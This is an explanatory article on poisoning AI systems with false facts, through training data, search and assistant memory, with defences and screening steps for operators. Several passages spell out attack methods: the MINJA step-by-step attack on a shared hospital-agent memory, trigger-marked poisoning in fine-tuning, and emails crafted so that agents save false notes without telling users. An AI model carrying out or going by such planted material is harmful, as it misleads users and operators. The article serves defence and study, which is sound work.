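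Alber and colleagues' study in Nature Medicine (2025) is more relevant because it concerned false medical claims. According to NYU Langone Health, where the team works, the researchers simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, and found a significantly greater risk of medical harm after corrupting 0.001 per cent of the data. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that 2,000 false articles on vaccines, or 1 million of 100 billion tokens, led to 4.8 per cent more harmful content. This is a modest change in replies across a subject, and it doesn't show that the model would reliably repeat a specific claim chosen by an attacker.

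The same attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles if its success depends on the poisoned share of the training data, but still only 2,000 if it depends on the number of poisoned articles. The result cannot settle which matters, because vaccine misinformation competes with both real medical writing and whatever misinformation the Pile already contained. The more useful finding for operators is that standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* likewise found that GPT-4o's benchmark scores were similar after fine-tuning on poisoned medical examples.

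Adding clean data can even strengthen an attack. In the ratings experiments, honest data on other subjects weakened the poison a little. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found the opposite in a rather strange experiment:

1. They told a model to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German.
2. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. It never answered in German.
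3. They repeated the fine-tuning with 100,000 extra lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The new copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time when an ordinary question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

Their explanation is that the 5,000 lists leave it unclear whether the German tendency belongs with number lists or with Michael, and training attaches it to the lists. The clean examples break this tie by showing lists without the tendency. Clarke and colleagues express the strength of the effect as

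*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*_p + *c*/(*a* + *q n*_c))

Here *n*_p and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to attach the tendency to the task and to the name, respectively. With the values they chose for illustration (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones raises *L* to 0.76. They offer the formula only as a possible mechanism.

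In a second experiment, which used visible text, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 600 examples in which the assistant used long-obsolete bird names when replying to a user named Michael. This made the model write like someone from the 19th century in 8.1 per cent of its replies to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples in which the assistant used modern bird names with other users raised that rate to 71.9 per cent.

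The effect requires a feature that marks the poisoned examples. When the researchers removed the names from the German experiment, the effect disappeared in all nine versions they tried. A false claim meant for everyone who asks about tomatoes has no such mark, so it would probably not spread this way. But marks can arise by accident. If every page from one forum begins with the same header, a model might learn to repeat that forum's false claims only when the header appears. An operator who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could then wrongly judge it safe.

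The most useful figure for a false fact is therefore probably the share of false statements among all statements on that subject, provided there are enough of them for the model to learn anything. A direct test would hold the number of false pages fixed and vary the number of true pages on the subject and, separately, the amount of unrelated text. None of these studies did that for a well-known fact.

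### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to poison models through public text is the Pravda network. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) described it as a group of about 150 sites that repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), whose developers excluded it from their model's training data. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, warned that the sites seemed to be written for chatbots more than for people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

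A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33.55 per cent of answers, debunked it in 48.22 per cent and gave no real answer in 18.22 per cent. These results don't prove that Russia poisoned the models' training, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a story published that morning without any change to its weights. Many readers took them as proof, and the headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) makes the same claim, although the NewsGuard passage quoted in the article refers to "retrieved data".

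*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes the problem's size and cause. On 22 April 2025 its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Of 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, usually while calling the claim unverified or disputed. The citations came almost entirely from very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers blame *data voids*, subjects that reliable sources barely cover, so a search finds mostly unreliable ones. They also criticise NewsGuard for choosing obscure questions and not publishing the full list.

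Their argument against grooming is weaker than their count. They reason that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations for all kinds of questions. But a sensible propagandist would target questions that nobody else answers, and could create such a question by inventing a story. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes data voids as blind spots that adversaries can both create and exploit. It chose topics where it had found a data void, and two models repeated contested or false claims in about 70 per cent of the relevant answers.

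Larger audits of broader questions have found much lower rates. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) analyse nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models to 6,000 questions about Ukraine. Fewer than 10 per cent of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives when the questions were drawn from propaganda, and the rate was even lower when they were drawn from ordinary news. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers about claims by one sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six supported or amplified the claims and 52 per cent rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026).

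These rates conflict less than they seem to. Greene and Shapiro's figure is a better guide to what someone following the war will usually read, and the 70 per cent figure is a better guide to what may happen when that person asks about an obscure allegation. None of the rates measures how much false information is in the weights.

### Falsehoods from search and falsehoods in the weights

A link to a Pravda page shows that the page was in the model's context, but not whether training on such pages has changed the model. A tester can check whether a story came from search or training by repeating the question with search off, as in the warranty test, or by finding out when the story first appeared. If it appeared after the model's training data ended, it can't have come from the weights. An operator can block a domain immediately, but this stops only the falsehoods that come from search.

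Much of the influence measured by auditors seems to come from search. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by a hostile state were cited in 34.6 per cent of answers in Russian, 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. Most of these citations were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and only 1 per cent were to the Pravda network. The researchers attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants choose sources. The answers were generally factual, so frequent citation of these sources does not imply that the answers were often false.

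Evidence about the weights is harder to get. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked for Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That number is tiny compared with the roughly 2 billion items in each monthly release, and developers filter the archive before using it.

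DFRLab then gave an older open model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening sentence of known articles to see whether it would supply the rest. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article by the Russian broadcaster RT with a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model failed to reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. It also mostly failed with articles from a Chinese network called Glassbridge, because the network's pages load their text with a script and the crawler had saved them empty. DFRLab could not test Pravda this way because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

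DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". That is fair if it means that some training text contains propaganda. But a model may recite an article and still call it false when asked about it, or absorb the article's claims from several paraphrases without being able to recite it. The belief tests described earlier would be more informative than asking a model for an article's next paragraph.

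Stronger evidence that a state can influence a model's weights comes from China, though it concerns attitudes more than facts. Waight, Yang and colleagues (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Nature, 2026) searched a large open collection of training text for material that matched media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. Such material made up 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language documents, but up to 24 per cent of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. After they trained Llama-2-13b further on as few as 6,400 such documents, nearly 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

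Commercial models also completed distinctive state-media phrases 3 to 10 per cent of the time, and Messing, one of the researchers, later found higher rates in newer models. A government that controls a country's press can have this effect without a secret network, because it already supplies much of what is written about it in the country's main language. *TildeOpen LLM* makes the same point about Russian, where the law suppresses competing accounts, and reports filtering some subjects especially strictly for that reason.

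*Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared open models adapted for Ukrainian and Russian users. It found that a Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when questioned in Russian, while the Russian-oriented one rejected it most. The mix of training text and the form of the question mattered more than where the model came from.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a newer campaign, in which a fake American think tank funded by Israel published more than half a million words on its website in nine days. The column warns that such text becomes part of a model's training data, but gives no evidence that the think tank's text did.

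### Why obscure subjects are most exposed

Suppose that 10 million pages in a training collection say Paris is the capital of France, and four give the correct opening date of the bridge. An attacker would need about 1.1 million false pages to make one in ten statements about France's capital false, but only 36 to make nine in ten statements of the bridge's opening date false.

Those 36 pages might still teach the model nothing, because a model needs repetition to learn an unfamiliar fact. In *Layer of Truth*, teaching a model each fact took dozens of texts, with no other subjects in the training data, and synthetic document finetuning usually took thousands of documents. But an attacker can keep adding pages while nobody adds correct ones. Copying one page a thousand times is easy, but developers remove duplicates, which is a particular problem for a network that mostly reposts other people's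 articles. Varied pages that appear to come from different publishers are more likely to stay in the training data.

In Churina and colleagues' experiment, common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones given the same treatment. This may follow from the rule for scores, since a false sentence moves ΔLL furthest when the model is confident of the truth. But the result may not hold for text from the web, because the experiment gave every fact the same mixture of true and false statements. The web has far more accurate pages to counter false claims about cheetahs than about a small town's bridge.

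Search has a similar weakness, and a single page can be enough to exploit it. But Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found hostile sources most often on well-documented topics, so data voids cannot explain every citation of them. On such topics, an assistant at least has better pages to choose from, and a reader who doubts the answer can find them too.

False claims can also move to pages that look more trustworthy. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia articles and user-written context notes on X often cited Pravda sites. An article in Lawfare describes how Storm-1516, another Russian operation, passes stories through so many outlets that they eventually appear in ordinary search results. A developer who blocks the original domain will miss these copies, which may look like independent confirmation when the subject is little known.

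Before training a model on new text, an operator can estimate the model's exposure to false facts by picking a few dozen obscure subjects that matter to its users and searching the text for each. The number of independent publishers matters more than the number of pages, so forty pages about a subject that all trace back to one publisher are more worrying than four pages from four different publishers.

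## False facts planted in an assistant's memory

A single false note in the memory of a person's assistant can be enough to mislead that person. The attacker does not need to change the model's weights or make false pages on the subject outnumber accurate ones.

### How a false note comes back

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe persistent memory as a cycle with three functions. *W* decides what to write down, *R* retrieves notes for a new request, and *G* generates the reply:

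- new memory = old memory + *W*(conversation, old memory)
- reply = *G*(new request, *R*(new request, new memory))

In some assistants, the model saves notes by calling a memory tool. In others, a separate program reads the conversation and extracts whatever looks worth keeping.

Suppose a gardener asks an assistant to summarise a web page that claims tomatoes ripen faster beside a playing radio. *W* may save the claim as a gardening tip. Many systems store each note with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the gardener asks about green tomatoes weeks later, *R* converts the question into a similar list and picks the notes with the closest numbers. This finds notes on the same subject, whether or not they are true. *G* then reads the tip along with the question and suggests playing a radio beside the tomatoes.

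When an assistant saves a stranger's claim from a web page, the saved note often leaves out where the claim came from. The software then presents the note to the model as something the assistant already knows. If the note describes the user, the model will probably take it for the user's own wish. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a marketing page that makes an assistant save a note that the user prefers a certain brand of drink.

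An attack has to succeed at every step, so

P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(used, if retrieved)

Some of the most alarming published percentages cover only the first of these.

### Recommendations planted by companies

The best evidence that people do this outside laboratories comes from Microsoft. In February 2026, its security researchers reported on 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic. They found about 50 different prompts written to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. The prompts came from 31 real companies, one of which sold security products. The companies spanned 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, software and recipe sites.

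The prompts were embedded in share links and buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the reader's assistant with a request already filled in. The request was to summarize the page, which the reader wanted, and to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts also included a paragraph of advertising. Free software generates the buttons, so companies need no expertise to use them.

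These figures count attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many notes assistants saved, or how many recommendations changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in its own Copilot. The count covers only emailed links, so it probably misses many buttons on websites.

Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, which the security company Forcepoint published in August 2026, describes a constructed case in which a travel assistant reads a web page whose hidden text names a fake agency as the official emergency booking provider. The assistant saves this claim to memory and a month later recommends the agency to a user with a cancelled flight. The post calls its example a concept, and the accompanying program imitates the assistant with fixed text patterns instead of a language model. According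 to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, researchers have demonstrated such attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. But neither Microsoft nor Forcepoint documents a customer harmed by a planted memory.

### Laboratory attacks by email and document

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested whether a single email could plant a false note in a personal agent's memory and change its later behavior. Their attack, MEMGHOST, uses a language model that they trained on a simulated agent to write emails that get a chosen false note saved. The attacker sees no response to the email. The researchers placed it among harmless emails in an inbox, let the agent process them, and then asked a relevant question in a new session. They counted the attack as a success only if the agent saved the note,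 gave the user no sign of it, and later acted on it.

| Agent and model | Agent checks email on its own | User asks it to check email | User also asks what it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

Five kinds of hand-written attack never succeeded against either model, so much of the danger comes from the training. An attacker with an arbitrary claim would probably have lower success rates than those reported, because the researchers selected their cases. They started with 200, kept the 108 in which the false note changed GPT-5.4's behaviour when they put it straight into memory, and used 56 of these for the final test.

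The last column shows how much a simple question can help. It made the user more likely to find out about the false note, but the agents still saved the note in 67.9 and 33.9 per cent of those tests, and the user would still have had to delete it.

An ordinary email can plant a false fact in an assistant's memory. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, give the example of an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed, which leads the agent to send the colleague's mail to the attacker. Across five agents, about 98 per cent of the planted items got into memory, and about 60 per cent later affected what the agent did.

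Pulipaka and colleagues planted notes in assistants' memory through documents such as news articles and legal filings. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8 per cent of the notes, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 notes that concerned actions. When a separate program managed the memory, 41.0 to 73.9 per cent of the conversation tests ended as the attacker intended.

In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one message to target an assistant's replies on a whole topic, such as health. The first part of the message mentions many aspects of the topic so that later questions will retrieve it. The second part is a short string tuned to force a particular reply. On the memory system MemoryOS, 46.5 per cent of later questions on the topic retrieved the message, and 76.6 per cent of those produced the chosen reply, so the attack succeeded for 35.6 per cent of questions. On another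 system, MemGPT, it succeeded for 18.1 per cent. Retrieval became less frequent as other notes accumulated.

The chosen reply was a fixed insult, so the experiment measures control over the model's output, not whether the model accepts a false fact. Tuning the string required access to a model's weights, and the tests used small open models. A string tuned on two model families failed completely on a third. A plausible email about a changed address is therefore a greater threat than this method to an operator whose model's weights are secret.

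### Private and shared memory

An attacker has to reach each victim separately when memories are private, but if all users share one memory, a single entry can reach anyone who asks about the subject. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack on shared memories that uses only ordinary queries.

The agents they tested store past requests together with the reasoning that answered them. For a new request, an agent retrieves the three to five most similar records and uses them as examples. The attack on a hospital agent worked like this:

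1. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a false explanation that A's data are now under patient B.
2. The agent repeats the explanation in its reasoning, and the system stores the record.
3. The attacker asks again with less and less of the explanation. The agent, following its earlier records, keeps supplying the rest.
4. The memory now contains a normal question about patient A, answered with patient B's data.
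5. Another user asks about patient A, and the agent follows the stored example.

On average, the agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2 per cent of the attacker's queries and 76.8 per cent of the victims' questions. The second figure ranged from 57.0 per cent on one set of hospital records to 98.9 per cent on a shopping task.

These memories were nearly empty at the start, and the attacker supplied at least a fifth of the queries. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of honest queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent on the first set of hospital records but stayed above 80 per cent on the other two datasets. As with ratings, honest input probably helps only if it is close enough to the attack's subject to compete with the false input.

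The paper cites ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of shared memory, but that setting controls training. Consumer assistants generally keep each user's memory separate, so MINJA matters most for agents that companies build for their own staff or customers. If 1 per cent of the heater company's 40,000 monthly conversations were about the warranty's length, one false shared entry could affect up to 400 conversations a month. Customers could not complain about an entry they could not see, but deleting it once would correct the error for everyone.

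### Agents that rewrite their own notes

Some agents also write down lessons from completed tasks. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which the record of one task becomes a malicious procedure that the agent reuses. Errors can grow even without an attacker, because the notes influence the agent's later work, which produces new notes.

Suppose the heater company's assistant reads a false note about a ten-year warranty and repeats the claim to a customer. The customer marks the conversation as resolved, and the assistant records that this answer worked well. After five such conversations, the memory contains six notes that agree. All six come from one person's claim, but an agent that counts agreement as confirmation will become more confident with each new note.

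*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) identifies three ways an agent can lose track of a claim's untrusted origin: the agent summarises the claim, a trusted tool repeats it, or an attacker manufactures agreement with it. These attacks succeeded up to 68 per cent of the time against existing defences, but never when the system fixed each note's origin when it was written and carried that origin into later summaries.

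*MemLineage* (2026) similarly records which notes the agent derived from which, and labels any note derived from an untrusted one as untrusted too. This tracking takes less than a millisecond per operation. The larger drawback is that the agent may no longer act on useful information from outside.

### What the defences stop and what they cost

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured both protection and its drawbacks on six models in November 2026. A simulated back-office assistant worked through 60 sessions, remembering details such as payment accounts and billing contacts for invented companies. Some correct details arrived in outside documents, as they do in real offices. Each model also received 150 planted items over five runs.

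Motwani compared an undefended memory with two defended ones. In the first, the software labelled each note as trusted or untrusted and showed the label to the model. In the second, the software also blocked an untrusted note from starting an action, such as a payment, until the user had confirmed it, and never merged trusted notes with untrusted ones. The simulated user approved one false value in ten. The last three columns come from separate runs without an attacker.

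| Model | Attacks that worked: no defence | Labels only | Rules enforced | Requests done correctly without asking: no defence | Labels only | Rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
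| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Labels were nearly sufficient for four models but clearly insufficient for Llama. An operator who relies on labels would have to retest whenever the model changes.

The 86 per cent figure is the same for every model because of how Motwani built the test. Of 105 requests, 15 depended for the first time on a detail from outside, and each of those required one exchange with the user. The system then stored the answer as the user's own and did not ask again. The number of exchanges therefore grows with the number of outside facts an assistant relies on, not with the number of requests.

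With labels alone, the careful models asked the user more questions. The software merged the user's answers with untrusted notes on the same subject, which made the merged notes untrusted, so the models asked again. More than half of Gemini's exchanges with the user were about something the user had already supplied.

Saving facts but refusing to save instructions would stop an outside page from planting an instruction in an assistant's memory, such as to always recommend a certain company. This defence does much less against false facts. In the runs without defences, planted instructions worked on only two of the six models, while a false value for a detail the user had never given worked on five, at rates from 44 to 100 per cent.

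How well asking the user works depends on how accurately the user answers. When Motwani's simulated user approved half of the false values, attacks on Llama succeeded 15 per cent of the time. The simulated user also always answered open questions correctly, whereas a real user might look up the answer in the same false email. If the assistant asked before every save instead of at first use, the user would get more questions, many of them about notes that the assistant would never need.

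Another weakness is that the request to remember a company, as in Microsoft's buttons, reaches the assistant as though the user had typed it. An assistant that trusts everything users say would therefore accept it. The operator could treat any pre-filled request as outside text and stop it from writing to memory.

Banning outside text from memory would be safer still, but would make the assistant less useful. Motwani cites an experiment by Cerruti and colleagues in which filtering notes by source cut legitimate actions from 93 to 53 per cent. A milder limit is to make notes expire, as Motwani's untrusted notes did after 20 sessions, but the assistant can still use a note before it expires. With the rules enforced, three models that previously had every detail they needed lacked one in 1 to 4 per cent of requests.

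Filters that look for suspicious content have a poor record:

- A keyword filter made no difference to any model in Motwani's test. The five commercial models saved something from only 12 per cent of the bluntly worded false documents, but from 53 per cent of the plainly worded ones, which give a keyword filter little to find.
- Against MEMGHOST, a filter on incoming email missed 92 per cent of the attacks. A monitor of the agent's actions missed 93 per cent on OpenClaw and 40 per cent on the Claude Code SDK.
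- Against MINJA, a detection prompt written for the hospital agent caught 261 of 270 malicious queries there and none on the other agents. A general prompt caught some everywhere but flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on one set of hospital records.
- Tian and colleagues found one filter that stopped their attack completely. It removed text that a language model found improbable, and it also blocked 71.8 per cent of harmless entries. A false fact in plain English would probably pass it.

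A filter can wrongly withhold notes without anyone noticing. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested defences on ordinary conversations with no attacker. One defence asked a model to judge each retrieved note without seeing the question or the original conversation. It withheld at least one note from 14.9 per cent of questions, and a blind check found 48 of 50 sampled removals unjustified. Accuracy did not measurably fall, but the test could have missed a loss of two or three percentage points.

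Scoring notes by how trustworthy they sound has a similar flaw. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that a confidently worded false note earns a high score. Its remedy caps the score according to the source:

trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content)

A confident tone can then no longer make up for an unknown website.

Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's notes and delete any they don't remember creating. This requires little from the operator, but Zhang and colleagues assume that users seldom look, which seems realistic. Operators need to know where each note came from. When Motwani withdrew every malicious document at the end of the undefended runs, between 67 and 93 per cent of the planted items that the models had saved were still there, but none remained when sources had been recorded. Motwani did not measure how many correct notes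 were also lost.

### One entry through the checks

A customer with a broken three-year-old heater tells the company's assistant that the heater came with a ten-year warranty. The warranty was for two years, but the company no longer sells the heater and the assistant has no record of the warranty terms. The assistant is about to save the claim for later conversations.

1. Check whether it is a fact or an instruction. It is a plain fact, so a ban on saving instructions lets it through.
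2. Score the risk. Faizan's scheme adds 30 points for wording that asks to be remembered, 30 for an unfamiliar outside contact, 40 for a contradiction and 20 for sensitive subjects such as payments. This claim scores 0, because there is no earlier record to contradict. Adding warranties to the sensitive subjects would raise it only to 20.
3. Record the source and decide how far to trust it. Motwani's rules trust the user, which suits an assistant that works for that user. Here the user gains from the claim. The company can trust customers about their own delivery addresses, but not about warranties.
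4. Save the claim with its source in the sentence: "The customer said on 3 March that the warranty lasts ten years." If another program later copies only the text, the source goes with it.
5. Ask at first use. When the customer requests a free repair, the note cannot authorise it. An employee sees the claim and its source, checks the sales record and corrects the period to two years. Asking the customer to confirm the claim would have been useless.
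6. Keep the label through any rewriting. If the assistant had already turned the claim into a general lesson about old heaters, the lesson would also need the "untrusted" label and a link to the conversation.
7. Remove what came from it. The employee deletes the false note and any summaries or lessons based on it, but keeps the delivery address that the customer gave in the same conversation. Motwani's labels cover a whole session and could not have separated the two. The employee then asks about the warranty in a new conversation to make sure the claim has gone.

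## Screening input before a model learns from it

Screening means looking for false training examples after collecting the data and before training on it. Operators have to remove these examples before training begins, whereas they can delete a false note from an assistant's memory at any time. The table lists the steps roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and the first four need little or no judgement about what is true.

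| Step | What it catches | What it misses | True material it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record where each example came from | Material from sources with a bad record | Falsehoods that a good source has repeated | Accurate posts on open sites, if the operator excludes those sites |
| 2. Exclude routes that need not teach facts | Every falsehood on those routes, recognisable or not | Falsehoods on the remaining routes | Things that only users know |
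| 3. Remove copies and coordinated submissions | Pasted text and bursts from linked accounts | One person with a single plausible claim | Honest reports that arrive together after a real event |
| 4. Set aside role-play and hypotheticals | Fiction that would read as fact | False premises that nobody marked as fiction | Accurate answers to "what if" questions |
| 5. Check claims against trusted sources | Claims that contradict the record | Claims the record doesn't cover | News and corrections that the record lacks |
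| 6. Hold doubtful items for people | Odd cases that software cannot settle | Anything the earlier steps did not flag | Material that goes out of date while it waits |

### Records, routes and copies

Provenance records reveal little poisoned data by themselves, but most of the later screening steps depend on them. The operator should record each example's source, its date, how it arrived and a random code for the account that supplied it. The code lets staff see that fifty ratings came from one account even after names are removed. OWASP also advises operators to keep a history of changes to each dataset, which makes tampering easier to detect.

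With these records, an operator can sort sources by whether anyone checks what goes into them. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Pile, the text collection used in its simulated attack. Its supplement classes medical abstracts, court opinions and patents as stable, and the open web, GitHub, Stack Exchange and YouTube subtitles as vulnerable because almost anybody can add to them. Excluding every vulnerable source would discard much accurate technical advice. Stable sources can also be wrong. Nobody can tamper with a book published before 1919, but its medical advice may be badly out of date, and vandalism of a little-read Wikipedia article can go unnoticed.

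The surest way to keep users' false claims out of a model is not to teach it facts from their conversations. The heater company could leave out all 60 conversations about the length of the warranty, which make up only 1.2 per cent of its training data, and have the assistant look up warranties in a product database. It would then not need a filter to recognise the 15 false ones. OWASP similarly suggests keeping information from users in a searchable store, where the operator can change it without retraining. But a company that learned no facts from its customers would miss some useful ones, since customers may be the first to notice that a thermostat fails in damp greenhouses.

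Exact copies are easy to find. To find reworded ones, it helps to group examples by what they claim, such as "warranty, length, ten years", and to check how many accounts made each claim and when. Fifteen conversations making the same claim from two accounts in one evening are suspicious. However, a genuine product recall would also produce hundreds of similar messages within days, so a burst justifies investigation but doesn't prove an attack.

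Removing duplicates can increase the share of false examples. Suppose the 45 accurate warranty conversations all quote the same sentence from the manual, and the software treats them as near-copies and keeps only five. If the 15 false ones all differ in wording, the software keeps them all, and the false share of the warranty conversations rises from 25 to 75 per cent. An operator can catch this by counting how many examples give each answer on important subjects before and after every screening step.

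### Fiction and hypothetical questions

The software has to read the whole conversation to recognise role-play. A user may write "imagine a world in which music ripens fruit" in the first message and ask about radio stations ten messages later, and the last reply would look like serious advice if read alone. The operator can leave such conversations out of the training data, or move them whole to a separate set for teaching the assistant to write fiction.

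The filter should discard a conversation if the reply depends on something that is true only in a made-up scenario. Discarding every sentence with "suppose" or "what if" would also remove useful questions. A customer who asks "Suppose my heater breaks after three years, am I covered?" is asking a real question, and the company wants the model to learn the accurate answer. The filter will still miss users who sincerely state a false premise, so the conversations it keeps have to go on to the fact-check.

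### Checking claims against a reference

Alber and colleagues built a filter that checks medical text claim by claim. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 breaks the text into short claims of three parts, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache".
2. Software looks for the claim closest in meaning in a *knowledge graph*, a database of linked facts. The version they used held 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 links between them.
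3. The software treats a claim as potentially harmful if the graph does not contain it.

The filter caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful passages. According to the supplement, 80.3 per cent of the passages it flagged were harmful, and 78.1 per cent of all its classifications were correct. Together these figures imply that it also flagged more than half of the harmless passages. The researchers designed it to screen a model's answers, where a false alarm might make the reader briefly doubt a sound answer. If used on training data, it would discard a large part of the sound medical text.

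Some of its difficulties would affect any filter of this kind. In early tests, the software tended to match "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" to the opposite claim, so the researchers added a separate check for negation. The reference also has to be fairly complete. Another well-known medical database they tried contained only about 11 per cent of the true, harmless relationships, so a filter using it would have treated most accurate statements as suspect.

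Other tests confirm that the reference matters more than the model doing the checking. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged. Extra reasoning hardly helped, and web search helped only moderately, although PolitiFact's verdicts were on the web. Supplying PolitiFact's own summaries raised the models' average score by 233 per cent. This is close to a best case, because somebody had already investigated every claim, and no such summary would exist for a newly invented claim about, for example, a small town's bridge.

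Searching the open web for confirmation has another weakness, which is that an attacker can publish the confirmation too. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tested models that forecast events from news articles, using 500 questions with known outcomes. An attacker who could only publish invented articles shifted the models' forecasts and left them highly confident. Checking against a list of references that the operator chose beforehand is safer.

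The text being checked can also sway the checking model. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model completely ignored an unreliable source, even when instructed to. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that two models moved towards a suggested answer even when the prompt described its source as right 0 per cent of the time. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found large differences between models. When the prompt described a source as 90 per cent reliable, Google's Gemma adopted its wrong answers in 58.6 per cent of cases and Claude in 20.3 per cent. An operator can avoid some of this by asking the checker an open question, such as how long the warranty lasts, without showing it the claim. Ordinary software can then compare the checker's answer with the claim.

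Having the checker reason before it gives a verdict also helps. In *Hail to the Thief*, a checking model that answered immediately missed almost 86 per cent of one kind of malicious text, while one that reasoned first missed 3.75 per cent. Reasoning also made the model reject slightly more good answers.

A claim can mislead even when its figures are correct. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on Facebook posts that made a misleading claim about arson arrests during the 2019–20 Australian bushfires and inflated the number of people involved. When they used the correct number, 24, but kept the misleading wording about arrests, the models still learned to say that police had arrested people for arson. A filter that checked only the numbers would have let those posts through.

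### Using the model's own beliefs as the filter

Operators without a good reference could use the model's own activations to judge whether a claim is true. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this on three models of about 7 billion weights. Each model wrote texts such as biographies, and the researchers removed doubtful claims before training the model on the rest. One filter kept claims that a reference document supported. Another kept claims that a probe, like the one in the belief tests, classified as true based on the model's activations.

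After training on text chosen by the probe, Mistral wrote new biographies in which 76.6 per cent of the claims were accurate. The figure was 69.5 per cent with the reference documents and 53.4 per cent when the researchers kept claims at random. The probe also gave the best or nearly the best results for the other models and subjects.

However, this work aimed to stop models from making things up, and its method would be poorly suited to continual learning. A probe accepts claims that match what the model has already learned, so it will tend to reject new information. When the researchers applied the probe for Llama 2 to Wikipedia biographies, it rejected every claim in them.

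### Why news looks like an attack

Suppose the heater company extends its warranty from two years to three on 1 June. By the middle of the month, customers have mentioned the new figure in a handful of conversations. These conversations contradict thousands of older ones, come from a few accounts, are all recent and all contain the same claim. They would look the same if the warranty had not changed and a few customers had agreed to say it had.

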